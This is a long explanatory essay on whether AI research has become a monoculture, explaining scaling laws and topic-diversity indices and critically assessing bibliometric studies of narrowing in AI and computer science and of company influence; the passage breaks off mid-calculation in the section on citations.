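# Is AI research a monoculture? Deep learning, scaling and the approaches they displaced

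## What does it mean to call AI research a monoculture?

A research monoculture is a field in which one approach takes most of the effort, while researchers pursue the alternatives too little to develop them or test them fairly. The word comes from farming, where planting a single crop can raise yields but exposes the whole harvest to the same pest. Koch and Peterson (2024) applied it to artificial intelligence in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. Their history of the field from 1956 to 2021 ends with most researchers building ever-larger models of one type, at the expense of other lines of work. According to AIhub's *report on the future of ai research* (2025), a panel of 24 AI researchers chaired by Francesca Rossi surveyed the state of the field from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and one of its report's 17 chapters is "Diversity of AI Research Approaches".

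### Neural networks, transformers and graphics chips

The model in question is the neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. The weights, or parameters, store what the network has learned.

Training sets the weights, so nobody has to write them by hand. The network produces a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence or whether a photograph shows a cat. The training program compares the prediction with the right answer and computes the size of the error, called the loss. It then works out how much each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss. After enough examples, the predictions become good. Machine learning refers to methods that derive their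 behaviour from data in this way, and deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

Networks differ in architecture, meaning which computations they perform and how these connect. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all parts of an input to one another, so a pronoun at the end of a paragraph can connect directly to a name at the start. Recurrent networks, the earlier standard for text, processed text one word at a time, while a transformer can process the words of its training text in parallel. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are transformers trained mainly to predict the next piece of text.

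Doing calculations side by side matters because of the hardware. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which takes very long if a chip does the steps in sequence. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does a great many of them at once. GPUs were designed for video games, and *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that they advanced AI without contributing any new theory of learning. They made it practical to use networks that had been too slow to train. The amount of calculation needed to train or run a model is called its compute.

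### From written rules to language models

Symbolic AI led the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 until the late 1980s. Its programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules, many of which engineers had extracted from human experts. The rules broke down outside narrow problems, and funding collapsed. Statistical methods took over in the 1990s and 2000s, when funders were asking for measurable scores. Decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks competed on fairly even terms, and each was popular for some years. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the annual ImageNet contest in image recognition. According to MacKenzie's *AI's Scale* (2026), it ran on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40 per cent below that of its best conventional rival. Koch and Peterson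 call it nearly identical to a network from 1989, except that it had 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. The transformer followed in 2017, and by 2019 researchers who worked on language were routinely starting from a large pretrained language model. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

### Scaling

AlexNet was a scaled-up version of a design from 1989, and the best-funded laboratories have since scaled up the transformer in the same way. Scaling means improving AI by increasing model size, data and compute while changing the method little. It became a strategy companies could budget for once researchers found that the gains followed a regular curve.

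The best-known measurements come from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They recorded the loss, which in a language model is low when the model has given high probability to the word that actually comes next. The results fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from size, data or compute. In simplified form it reads:

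loss = a × compute^(−b)

Here a is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary, and b sets how fast the loss falls. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues found b to be about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The formula assumes enough data and a suitably sized model for each compute budget. It cannot hold for ever, because the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

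These returns diminish steeply, but laboratories have paid for them anyway. MacKenzie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes between eight and a half and ten years. A modest drop in loss can accompany a large change in what a model does. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which by Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size would alone lower the loss by about 30 per cent. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), nobody had trained for or anticipated this ability.

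Two further findings from 2020 help to explain why scaling drew effort away from design. Kaplan and colleagues found that the exact shape of the transformer barely mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. They also concluded that a growing compute budget should go mainly into larger models, advice that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects to the building of GPT-3. A laboratory manager who read Kaplan's paper had good reason to buy chips before hiring people to redesign the network. But most of the experiments varied one architecture, and the small effect of width and depth inside a transformer is not evidence about designs that nobody had trained at that size.

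Scaling has since spread beyond the prediction of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. The researchers used over 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law for this stage and found a different, S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. They could predict the rest of a run from its first part, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Developers also scale the compute a model uses to answer a question. The model generates a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before it answers, so a harder question can receive more compute without any change to the weights.

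### Three claims in one word

People who call AI research a monoculture may mean that one approach dominates, that the range of ideas has shrunk, or that better ideas were lost. Each of these claims could be true without the others, and evidence for one does little to support the others, though writers often treat them as a single claim.

Dominance is the easiest to check, because it can be measured as a share of papers, money, compute or top places in the rankings. There is little left to dispute about deep learning's dominance. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches. Publication on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed roughly flat, so their share of the growing field fell. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) found transformers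 in all top five places on the largest image-classification benchmark (a shared task with a dataset and a score), five years after the architecture had appeared as a tool for translation.

Whether the range of ideas has shrunk is a separate question. If as many people work on Bayesian methods as in 2010, and ten times as many work on neural networks, the field has become lopsided without losing a topic. It may even have gained some, since the newcomers divide their own subject into new specialities. Showing that the range has shrunk requires measuring thematic diversity over time, which means tracking how many topics the research covers, how evenly it is spread across them, and how different they are. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) attempted this and reported that diversity had stagnated, which is a weaker finding than decline.

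The claim that better ideas were lost is by far the hardest to prove, because it concerns research that nobody did. A method that trails on today's tests might be worse, or it might have had a hundredth of the money. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that the only way to find out is to put similar time and energy into the alternatives. Small trials are a poor substitute. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning methods that look superior on a small compute budget fall behind on a large one, and a method that looks inferior on a small budget could likewise pull ahead on a large one.

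The history of deep learning itself offers one suggestive case. Around 2000, support vector machines did better on the tests of the day, and most researchers left neural networks alone. Lotfi and colleagues call that choice locally rational but, in hindsight, misleading, since more data and faster chips later reversed the ranking. So a field can put aside a winning idea for years. The episode also gives some support to the other side, because a small group kept working on neural networks and they did win in the end. But we can't tell from this case how many other ideas had no such group.

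"Better" is also ambiguous, because the methods of the 1990s and 2000s differed in more than accuracy. A person can follow the steps of a small decision tree, and support vector machines came with mathematical guarantees that deep networks lack. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes the loss as one of alternatives with "different epistemic strengths". It is far easier to argue that AI gave up intelligibility to gain accuracy than that a neglected method would by now be outperforming transformers on the tasks transformers are used for.

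The definition at the start of this section requires that one approach dominates and others are neglected, but it leaves open whether the neglected ideas were any good. A field could meet the definition and still have chosen the right approach, but it would have no way of knowing, because it had neglected the alternatives.

### Research and deployment

A related literature uses "monoculture" in a different sense. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss the case in which all decisions of a certain type come from the same algorithm, as when every employer screens applicants with one product. The worry is that every employer will reject the people the algorithm rates poorly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extends this worry to large general-purpose models. If most products in a domain adapt the same one or two models, they may all fail the same people.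 Scientists in any discipline who rely on the same few AI assistants might also drift towards the same analyses, a possibility that *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examines for social science.

All of these are about many users sharing a system that already exists. A research monoculture is about which systems get developed, and either can occur without the other. Ten companies could each train their own transformer on their own data, and an applicant rejected by one might do well with another, even though the same research was behind all ten. A single product could also take the whole market in a field with a dozen thriving designs.

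Conclusions about deployment therefore may not apply to research. Hedden and Raghavan find algorithmic monoculture less harmful than its critics suppose. One of their reasons is that the number of people left without work depends on the number of jobs, whichever algorithms rank the applicants. That has no bearing on scientific method. They grant that several different algorithms of equal quality can pool more information and explore more than one can, but add that a single system could in principle gain the same benefit by combining them into an ensemble. This remedy fails in research because an ensemble cannot include methods that nobody has developed.

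### Uniform at one level, varied at another

How uniform the field looks also depends on how closely one examines it. Bommasani and colleagues describe thirty years of homogenisation in three stages. Machine learning let one general algorithm serve many applications, deep learning let one architecture serve many, and foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, let a single trained model serve many. By 2021, they note, researchers were applying similar transformers to text, images, speech, tables, protein sequences, organic molecules and reinforcement learning.

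That list can support either side. All seven entries use the same architecture, but they cover an unusually wide range of problems, several of which had little to do with AI a generation earlier. Sharing an architecture helped produce that range. Fishman and Hancox-Li, who criticize the trend, concede that a shared architecture lets vision specialists read papers on language and borrow their techniques.

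Whether AI research looks like a monoculture depends on the date as well as the level of description. Fishman and Hancox-Li separate a wave of unification around 2015, when deep learning pushed other general-purpose methods to the margins, from the later spread of transformers. Between the two, deep learning was nearly everywhere, but vision researchers used convolutional networks, which scan an image patch by patch, and language researchers used recurrent networks. Today there is still variety in training methods. Khatri and colleagues write that the initial training of language models has converged on standard recipes but reinforcement learning has not. The reinforcement learning recipes they compared, including those of DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax, differ in design, and their performance plateaus at different levels. Reinforcement learning is an old and once separate line of research,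 with roots in a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s. Its return is one of the decade's larger changes in training methods, but it would not show up in a count of architectures.

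## Has the range of AI research narrowed?

The range of topics in AI research widened for several years after 2012 and stopped widening around 2017. Since then a few topics, above all large language models, have taken a much larger share of the papers. Many smaller topics survive, and some have grown. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on the measure. The study that reports the sharpest narrowing measured all of computer science, not just AI.

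### How to measure diversity

A field's variety is the number of topics in it, its balance is how evenly the field is divided among them, and its disparity is how much they differ from each other. A meadow with five species of grass has more variety than one with a grass, an orchid and a thistle, but less disparity.

An invented field with three topics shows how the usual measures differ. In the first year, 50 per cent of its papers are on deep learning for vision, 30 per cent on deep learning for language and 20 per cent on symbolic AI. Some years later, the shares are 50, 45 and 5 per cent. The distance between two topics ranges from 0, for identical topics, to 1, for topics with nothing in common. The two kinds of deep learning are only 0.2 apart because they share most of their methods. Each is 0.9 from symbolic AI.

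Variety is the same in both years, since there are still three topics. The change in balance shows up in the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squared shares:

first year: 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38

later: 0.50² + 0.45² + 0.05² = 0.455

The index is the probability that two papers drawn at random are on the same topic, so a higher number means a less balanced field. It doesn't measure how different the topics are, so it would rise just as much in a field made up of three unrelated subjects as in one made up of three closely related ones.

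The Rao-Stirling index adds disparity. For every pair of topics one multiplies the first share by the second share by the distance, and then adds up the products. Each pair counts twice, once in each order:

first year: 2 × (0.50 × 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.9) = 0.348

later: 2 × (0.50 × 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.176

The index is the average distance between two papers drawn at random, and it has halved. Pairs that include symbolic AI accounted for 0.288 of the original 0.348, so the index falls steeply when symbolic AI shrinks, even though the other two topics are now almost equal in size.

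The Weitzman measure, from the economist Martin Weitzman, reflects which kinds of research a field still has, regardless of their shares. It is calculated by joining the two closest topics, then joining the next closest to that group, and adding up the distances at which the joins occur. Here that gives 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 in both years. The total would stay at 1.1 if symbolic AI shrank to a single paper, and would drop to 0.2 if that paper disappeared too. From the same data, one researcher could report that diversity had not changed, another that concentration had risen by a fifth, and a third that diversity had halved.

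The distances matter as much as the shares, and researchers set them in different ways. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), which measures how many subjects individual papers combine, bases its distances on OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that sorts topics into subfields and fields. Two topics in the same subfield are 1/3 apart, two in different subfields of one field are 2/3 apart, and two in different fields are 1 apart. If all three topics in the example were in one subfield, every distance would be 1/3, and the same shift in shares would lower the Rao-Stirling index by 12 per cent, from 0.207 to 0.182, instead of by half.

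### AI preprints up to 2020

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos applied all three measures to AI. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, an open archive of scientific preprints. About 89,000 of these had one of arXiv's labels for artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural computing. To include AI research from other fields, they identified terms typical of the labelled papers and added other arXiv papers that used those terms unusually often.

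To find out what the papers were about, the team used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. One group contained "infection", "pandemic" and "virus", and another "driving", "vehicle" and "road". The model found 750 such topics, and the team dropped 193 of them, mostly collections of stock academic phrases that turned up in more than a tenth of the papers. The team then calculated each remaining topic's share of the literature for each year, and treated two topics as close if they often appeared in the same papers.

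Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017 on the Herfindahl and Rao-Stirling indices, which gave nearly the same results. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and more smoothly before it too levelled off. One version of it rose again and then dropped in 2020, a year for which the team had only eight months of papers.

Measured diversity rose after 2012, while deep learning was displacing its rivals, which does not fit a simple account of monoculture. Symbolic methods lost ground, and from the middle of the decade so did statistical methods outside deep learning. But research on vision and language grew quickly, as did work on security, privacy, robotics, recommendation systems and the social effects of computing. Deep learning was opening up many subjects, and diversity measured with a topic model reflects subjects as well as methods.

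Klinger and colleagues tested whether their choices had produced the result. They redefined AI by citations, including papers that cited a sample of their corpus or were cited by it. They replaced their topic model with an older and more widely used one, and ran it twenty times with between 200 and 400 topics. Because 60 per cent of their AI papers dated from after 2018, which could have skewed the topics towards recent trends, they also built a collection with 1,000 papers from each year between 2010 and 2020. The rise and the levelling-off mostly held in all three tests, and the main exceptions were some versions of the Weitzman measure.

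A decline appeared only in some versions of the analysis. Klinger and colleagues nevertheless call their findings "broadly consistent with the idea of a narrowing". *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay for the OECD, goes a little further and presents the same study as evidence of stagnation "and even decline". It treats the result as surprising because so many new papers might have widened the range. But an index built from each topic's share of research does not rise just because the field grows, since the shares stay the same if every topic doubles in size. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their relative measures may underestimate the range of ideas that a growing community explores.

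Two features of the data could have distorted the trend. First, habits of posting preprints changed. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, traced the publication histories of people who posted their first computer science paper on the archive, and found that most had already published elsewhere. Some of the increase in diversity after 2012 may therefore come from long-established communities that had only just begun to use the archive. Second, the count excludes very common topics, which could have hidden some concentration, since a method that nearly everyone mentions would be left out.

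Individual organisations may not have narrowed their research. Company research covered a smaller range than academic research, but between 2018 and 2020 diversity within individual organisations tended to rise slightly, mostly by too little to distinguish from zero. The field's overall diversity can stay the same even when many organisations broaden their research, if they all broaden it in the same direction. The data end in August 2020, so they don't cover the period since ChatGPT's release.

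### Computer science from 1990 to 2025

A much larger study found a sharp turn in the same year, 2017. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.18 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They picked ten keywords from each abstract, favouring words that were frequent in that abstract and rare in others, and counted how many papers shared each keyword in a given year.

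From these counts they computed a Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the uses. In the three-topic example it would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. In Lu and colleagues' data it stayed near 0.26 through the rise of the web and the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, then climbed to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. The Gini coefficient for citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, and then fell slightly.

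Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent. Part of this growth came from researchers who changed fields. Lu and colleagues assigned each of 3.7 million authors to AI, systems (such as networks, databases and security) or theory, according to where most of their papers fell in each year. They found 918,862 switches between fields, of which 53.8 per cent ended in AI. The rest ended in systems or theory, and some of those began in AI, but more people joined AI than left it in every year.

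In Lu and colleagues' regression, researchers are most likely to switch 31.8 years after their first publication, which is late career by most standards. The paper gives this figure as an age, and describes the typical recruit as a moderately successful researcher in mid-career. Whatever their career stage, the people most likely to switch had already built a reputation in other work, with a publication record around the 82nd percentile.

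They also examined 73,089 peer reviews of papers submitted to 45 conferences and workshops. Reviewers rate their confidence in their own judgement from 0 to 5, and the average fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025. The proposed explanations are an influx of newcomers, papers that use AI methods outside the reviewer's speciality, and the difficulty of finding an expert for every submission. This is weak evidence of narrowing. If everybody worked on the same thing, reviewers should find submissions more familiar, so falling confidence fits a growing variety of papers at least as well. The mix of venues also changed. In the study's list, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is the only venue with reviews dated before 2021, and the reviews from most of the others begin in 2023 or 2024.

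The study also tracks the births and deaths of ideas, using nouns as a proxy. A noun counts as a stable idea in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new in the first year it qualifies and dead once it has failed to qualify for three consecutive years. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and after the transformer in 2017, then shrank each time. Deaths came in similar waves, sometimes with a delay.

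After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. It has already begun to turn down during the expansion of large language models. Lu and colleagues infer that each breakthrough attracts so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one would have to come. They found a similar cycle in structural biology, where the number of new ideas rose and fell with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging proteins, and again, more weakly, with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Cryo-electron microscopy came out of academic instrument-building, so the cycle does not seem to require a large company.

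### Did AI narrow, or did computer science move into AI?

These results are only indirect evidence about AI. If computer scientists leave databases and cryptography for AI, computer science becomes more concentrated even if the mix of topics within AI stays the same. Suppose computer science has 100 equally common keywords, 40 of which belong to AI. If AI's share then rises from 40 to 55 per cent, and the keywords within each group stay equally common, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.15, twice the increase that Lu and colleagues measured. Real keywords overlap between fields and are unequal to begin with, so the true effect will differ, but migration alone could plausibly account for much of the measured rise.

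The newcomers might even broaden AI, since they bring methods and problems from elsewhere. They also may not be moving into deep learning, because the AI category in this study includes fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms, automated planning and the semantic web, an attempt to label web pages so that machines can reason about them. Several of these belong to traditions that deep learning displaced.

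Lu and colleagues compared AI with the rest of computer science in one respect, the gain and loss of ideas, and the result is evidence against a narrowing of AI. After each breakthrough, AI gained more new ideas than the other fields and lost fewer, and its lead grew with the second wave. Outside AI, the rate of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level. If nouns are a fair stand-in for ideas, the decline is in the fields that people are leaving.

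New nouns are doubtful evidence of new ideas. "Attention" and "diffusion" were ordinary words in computer science long before they named AI methods, so a count of single nouns would miss both methods, while "covid" would count as a new idea in 2020. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with noun phrases and saw the same waves, which partly answers the objection. But the threshold of ten papers is fixed while the literature grows, so it becomes easier to cross every year, and some of the apparent new ideas may reflect the larger number of papers.

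The evidence for the apparent exhaustion of ideas is even weaker. To estimate each ceiling, Lu and colleagues fitted a curve with six adjustable parameters to each period separately, but the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six annual values. Such a flexible curve can fit almost any series that short, so a good fit is weak evidence that a ceiling exists. The latest downturn may also partly reflect incomplete data, because a noun needs ten papers in the following year to qualify, and the data end in December 2025, before most databases have caught up with recent work. Li and colleagues ended one of their own series at 2023 because its source bibliography was still adding papers. Lu and colleagues themselves describe the period after 2022 as too short for a definitive claim.

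The keyword result is more robust. Lu and colleagues found the same turn in 2017 whether they used five, ten or fifteen keywords per abstract. However, they did not report a test with equal numbers of papers from each year, which Klinger and colleagues had done. The test matters because a larger collection repeats common words more often and contains more words that occur only once, which can by itself raise a Gini coefficient. But the literature had also been growing before 2017 without any such effect, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

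*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and also supports the view that computer science has become more uniform. It represents each paper by its word frequencies rather than its topics. It then measures the distance between the papers in each of thousands of random pairs, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Like the Rao-Stirling index, the result is an average distance between two random papers.

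Among computer science preprints, this distance shrank by about 0.003 a year between 2015 and 2022, and slightly more slowly afterwards. The total over the decade was 0.03, a larger change than it sounds because two random papers share so little that the distances are all near 1. In physics, the distance shrank a third as fast and stopped shrinking after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the convergence in computer science to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. They see no sign that writing with chatbots caused it, because the decline was well under way before ChatGPT and did not speed up afterwards.

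Their figures show a nearly straight line from 2015, the first year they examined, with no break in 2017. Some of the convergence may also reflect more standardised formats. In health and life sciences, most of the apparent decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, funding and the like, but they applied this filter only to the biomedical papers. The share of computer science papers that follow one common order of five sections rose from 25 to 55 per cent. Greater length cannot explain the trend, because papers in physics and mathematics lengthened faster and hardly converged. But this study, too, covers all of computer science, so it cannot distinguish a narrowing of AI research from its growth within the field.

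### Inside AI since 2017

The most detailed recent count for AI itself is in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which uses keywords extracted from 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at five leading conferences: ACL for language, CVPR for vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for machine learning in general. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19 per cent of the 19,800 papers accepted that year. Papers on diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

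Other topics grew without any sudden jump. Reinforcement learning's share of conference papers rose only from 5.6 per cent in 2017 to 6.1 per cent in 2025, although the number of papers on it rose from about 138 to 1,202 as the conferences grew.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that effort is concentrating on fewer dominant themes, most clearly at ACL, where the five largest topics have taken a steadily increasing share. The number of ACL papers on several older problems has stopped growing or fallen. These problems include working out which words in a text refer to the same person and deciding which sense of an ambiguous word a writer meant. ACL accepted 357 papers in 2017 and 4,547 in 2025, so even a topic with a steady number of papers lost most of its share.

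This is better evidence of narrowing within AI than anything in the studies of computer science as a whole, but it still depends on labels. A researcher who used to write about "neural machine translation" may now work on the same problem with a large language model and choose that as the keyword, so a new label may reflect only a change of method. The count also depends heavily on how labels are grouped. The figure of 3,720 includes every keyword containing "language model", while the single label "large language models" covers about 1,296 papers, or 6.5 per cent. Khanbayov and Kurban counted topics without computing a diversity index, so they provide no single number to compare with the results up to 2020.

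*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports more continuity. It sorts papers on language processing from an earlier and a later period into 70 topics, to check that the two sets are comparable. In 39 of the topics, which hold 62 per cent of the papers, the papers are fairly evenly divided between the two periods. The test counts a split of 60 to 40 as even, so a topic could lose a third of its share and still pass. A Weitzman measure would register the disappearance of a topic, but every topic contains papers from both periods.

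Researchers have also changed where they publish, which can make a single conference look narrower or broader than the research behind it. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language researchers. Until 2020 they published around 80 per cent of their papers at conferences and journals devoted to language. By 2025 that share had fallen to 63 per cent, while the share at general machine-learning conferences had risen from about 4 per cent in 2015 to 31 per cent. Jurgens attributes the move more to changing publication conventions than to changes of topic.

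A surge of language papers at NeurIPS or ICLR therefore partly reflects the same kind of research moving from other conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban pooled five conferences, which removes only some of the problem because they left out EMNLP and NAACL, two other large language conferences. As a result, they count work that moves from EMNLP to NeurIPS as new.

Research on language models has spread well beyond these conferences. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 16,193 papers on language models at 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. These papers would span much of computer science if they were sorted by problem instead of technique.

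Because the number of AI researchers has grown, a topic's share of papers can fall even if the number of people working on it doesn't. Li and colleagues found that nearly all the increase in AI papers since 2010 came from more authors rather than more papers per author, as it did in computer science generally.

In Khanbayov and Kurban's figures, some topics grew but still lost share. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, roughly kept pace, peaking at 2.5 times its 2022 level. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones, peaked at 2.1 times its 2022 level, and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data, peaked at 1.6 times. Both had lost share by 2025. The number of people working on an idea may matter more than their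 share of the field when judging whether the idea is getting a fair test. Share matters more for jobs, funding and reviewers' attention, because minority topics compete for these with everything else.

In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) examined whether new papers still change the direction of research, using 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, including rejected ones. A paper's disruptiveness score is high when the work it builds on is far, in the citation network, from the work that later builds on it. The yearly average score stayed between 0.75 and 0.82, with no steady decline. Accepted and rejected papers had practically the same average, whereas the rejected ones should have scored higher if reviewers had been screening out papers that change direction.

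That is some evidence against stagnation, but Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers, so the count misses ideas that took hold elsewhere. A paper can also redirect research within deep learning without leading anyone to work outside it.

The same holds for most of the new topics. Khanbayov and Kurban list ten that were spreading fastest in 2025, including reasoning, agents built on language models, video generation, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. These topics add to the variety of AI research, but nearly all of them are ways to build, use or study large neural networks, so the distances between them are short and they would add little to a Rao-Stirling index. The state space model is the closest on the list to a rival of the transformer. It is a network that reads a text in order and carries forward a compact summary instead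 of comparing every part with every other. The number of papers on it rose from 3 in 2023 to 42 in 2025, or about one paper in 470.

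## Did companies narrow it?

Up to 2020, companies published on a narrower range of AI topics than universities did, and they now build nearly all the leading models. There is much less evidence that they changed what other researchers work on. University researchers had already shown that deep learning worked before the large technology companies invested in it, so some of the concentration would probably have happened without them.

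### What companies published

*A narrowing of AI research?* also compares papers that have at least one company author with papers that have none. A bigger collection covers more topics simply because of its size, so Klinger and colleagues drew 1,000 papers from each group, all posted after 2015, and calculated the diversity of each sample. They did this 30 times for each of nine versions of the calculation, three for each of three diversity measures. Company papers were less diverse in all nine versions.

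Companies devoted relatively more of their papers to language, vision, recommendation systems, online advertising and ways to run neural networks faster on GPUs. They also favoured reinforcement learning and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Academics wrote relatively more about symbolic methods, statistical methods outside deep learning, and swarm algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating flocks or insect colonies. They also did more work on medical scans, patient care, epidemics, law and ethics. Most of these differences match what technology companies sell. One exception is self-driving vehicles, which took up a larger share of academic papers than of company papers.

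About 60 per cent of the company papers also had an author at a university or other educational institution, so the two groups are less distinct than they sound. The comparison group pools hundreds of universities with hospitals and government laboratories, while a few large firms account for much of the company research. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing a few organisations with many.

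Klinger and colleagues dealt with this by running a regression on 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. It estimates how much companies differed in diversity from other organisations that published as many papers in the same year, between 2018 and 2020. This is a better test, but the result is weaker. The regression produces 18 estimates, because it covers nine versions of diversity, each with and without a fixed effect (a separate adjustment for every organisation). The published results mark all 18 as statistically significant, including one with a t-value of −0.15. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and only five of the 18 are beyond about ±2, the conventional threshold for significance.

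Three of those five come from the versions with fixed effects, which cannot measure the difference. A fixed effect for Google absorbs everything about Google that stayed the same from 2018 to 2020, including the fact that it is a company. Adding any amount to the general company effect and subtracting it from each company's own fixed effect would leave the predictions unchanged, so the reported coefficient depends on an arbitrary choice, such as which organisation is the baseline. The larger coefficients in these versions are therefore not evidence of a stronger effect, although Klinger and colleagues interpret them that way. The fixed-effects versions could measure the difference only if some organisations had changed type during those years.

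That leaves nine usable estimates. Eight are negative, which means companies were narrower, but only two of those have t-values below −2. Even those t-values may be overstated, because three years of data from one university are not three independent observations. Companies probably were somewhat narrower for their size, but the regression falls well short of proving it.

MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, like Google and Microsoft, had some of the least diverse research in the data for the amount they published. The margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that the divide may be as much between leading institutions and the rest as between companies and universities.

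Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also found a contrast between the sectors, using a different method. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, they examined papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020 and measured how unusual each paper's combination of references was, on the theory that papers drawing on literatures rarely cited together are more likely to be novel. In 2020 the median score of purely academic teams was 2.8 times that of purely industrial ones. Academic teams still scored higher after adjustments for subfield, year, team size and the authors' seniority and citation records. The novelty of single papers is not the same as the range of a whole group's research, but the result makes it less likely that the contrast is an artifact of one topic model.

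### Why the companies' own papers can't explain it

Companies wrote too few of the papers to narrow the field by themselves. The 15 most active firms helped write almost 60 per cent of AI preprints in the mid-2000s, when very few preprints existed, and about 25 per cent between 2015 and 2019. By early 2020 their share had fallen below 20 per cent, because other organisations' output was growing faster. A rising corporate share therefore can't be why diversity stopped growing around 2017.

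The way the Rao-Stirling index is calculated also implies that if companies narrowed AI research, they must have done it mainly by influencing everybody else. The index averages the distance between random pairs of papers. If companies contribute a fifth of the papers, both papers in a pair come from companies in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases, so how similar company papers are to one another hardly affects the average.

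### Citations and joint papers

Klinger and colleagues looked for this influence in citations and found that papers with a company author averaged 26.5, compared with 13.6 for the others. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) repeats the finding as evidence of the private sector's outsized influence. But the median was one citation for company papers and zero for the rest, so most of the gap in the averages comes from a small number of highly cited papers. Klinger and colleagues take the difference in medians as a sign that outliers don't explain the gap, though a difference of one citation is weak evidence for that. The most cited paper, with 10,683 citations, had no company author.

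Companies might simply work on more popular topics. To check, Klinger and colleagues fitted a model to about 57,000 papers that holds constant the year, the size of the collaboration and, in three of its four versions, the topics. The coefficient for company involvement is 0.90 without topics and between 0.76 and 0.84 with them. These coefficients apply to the logarithm of expected citations, so they have to be converted:

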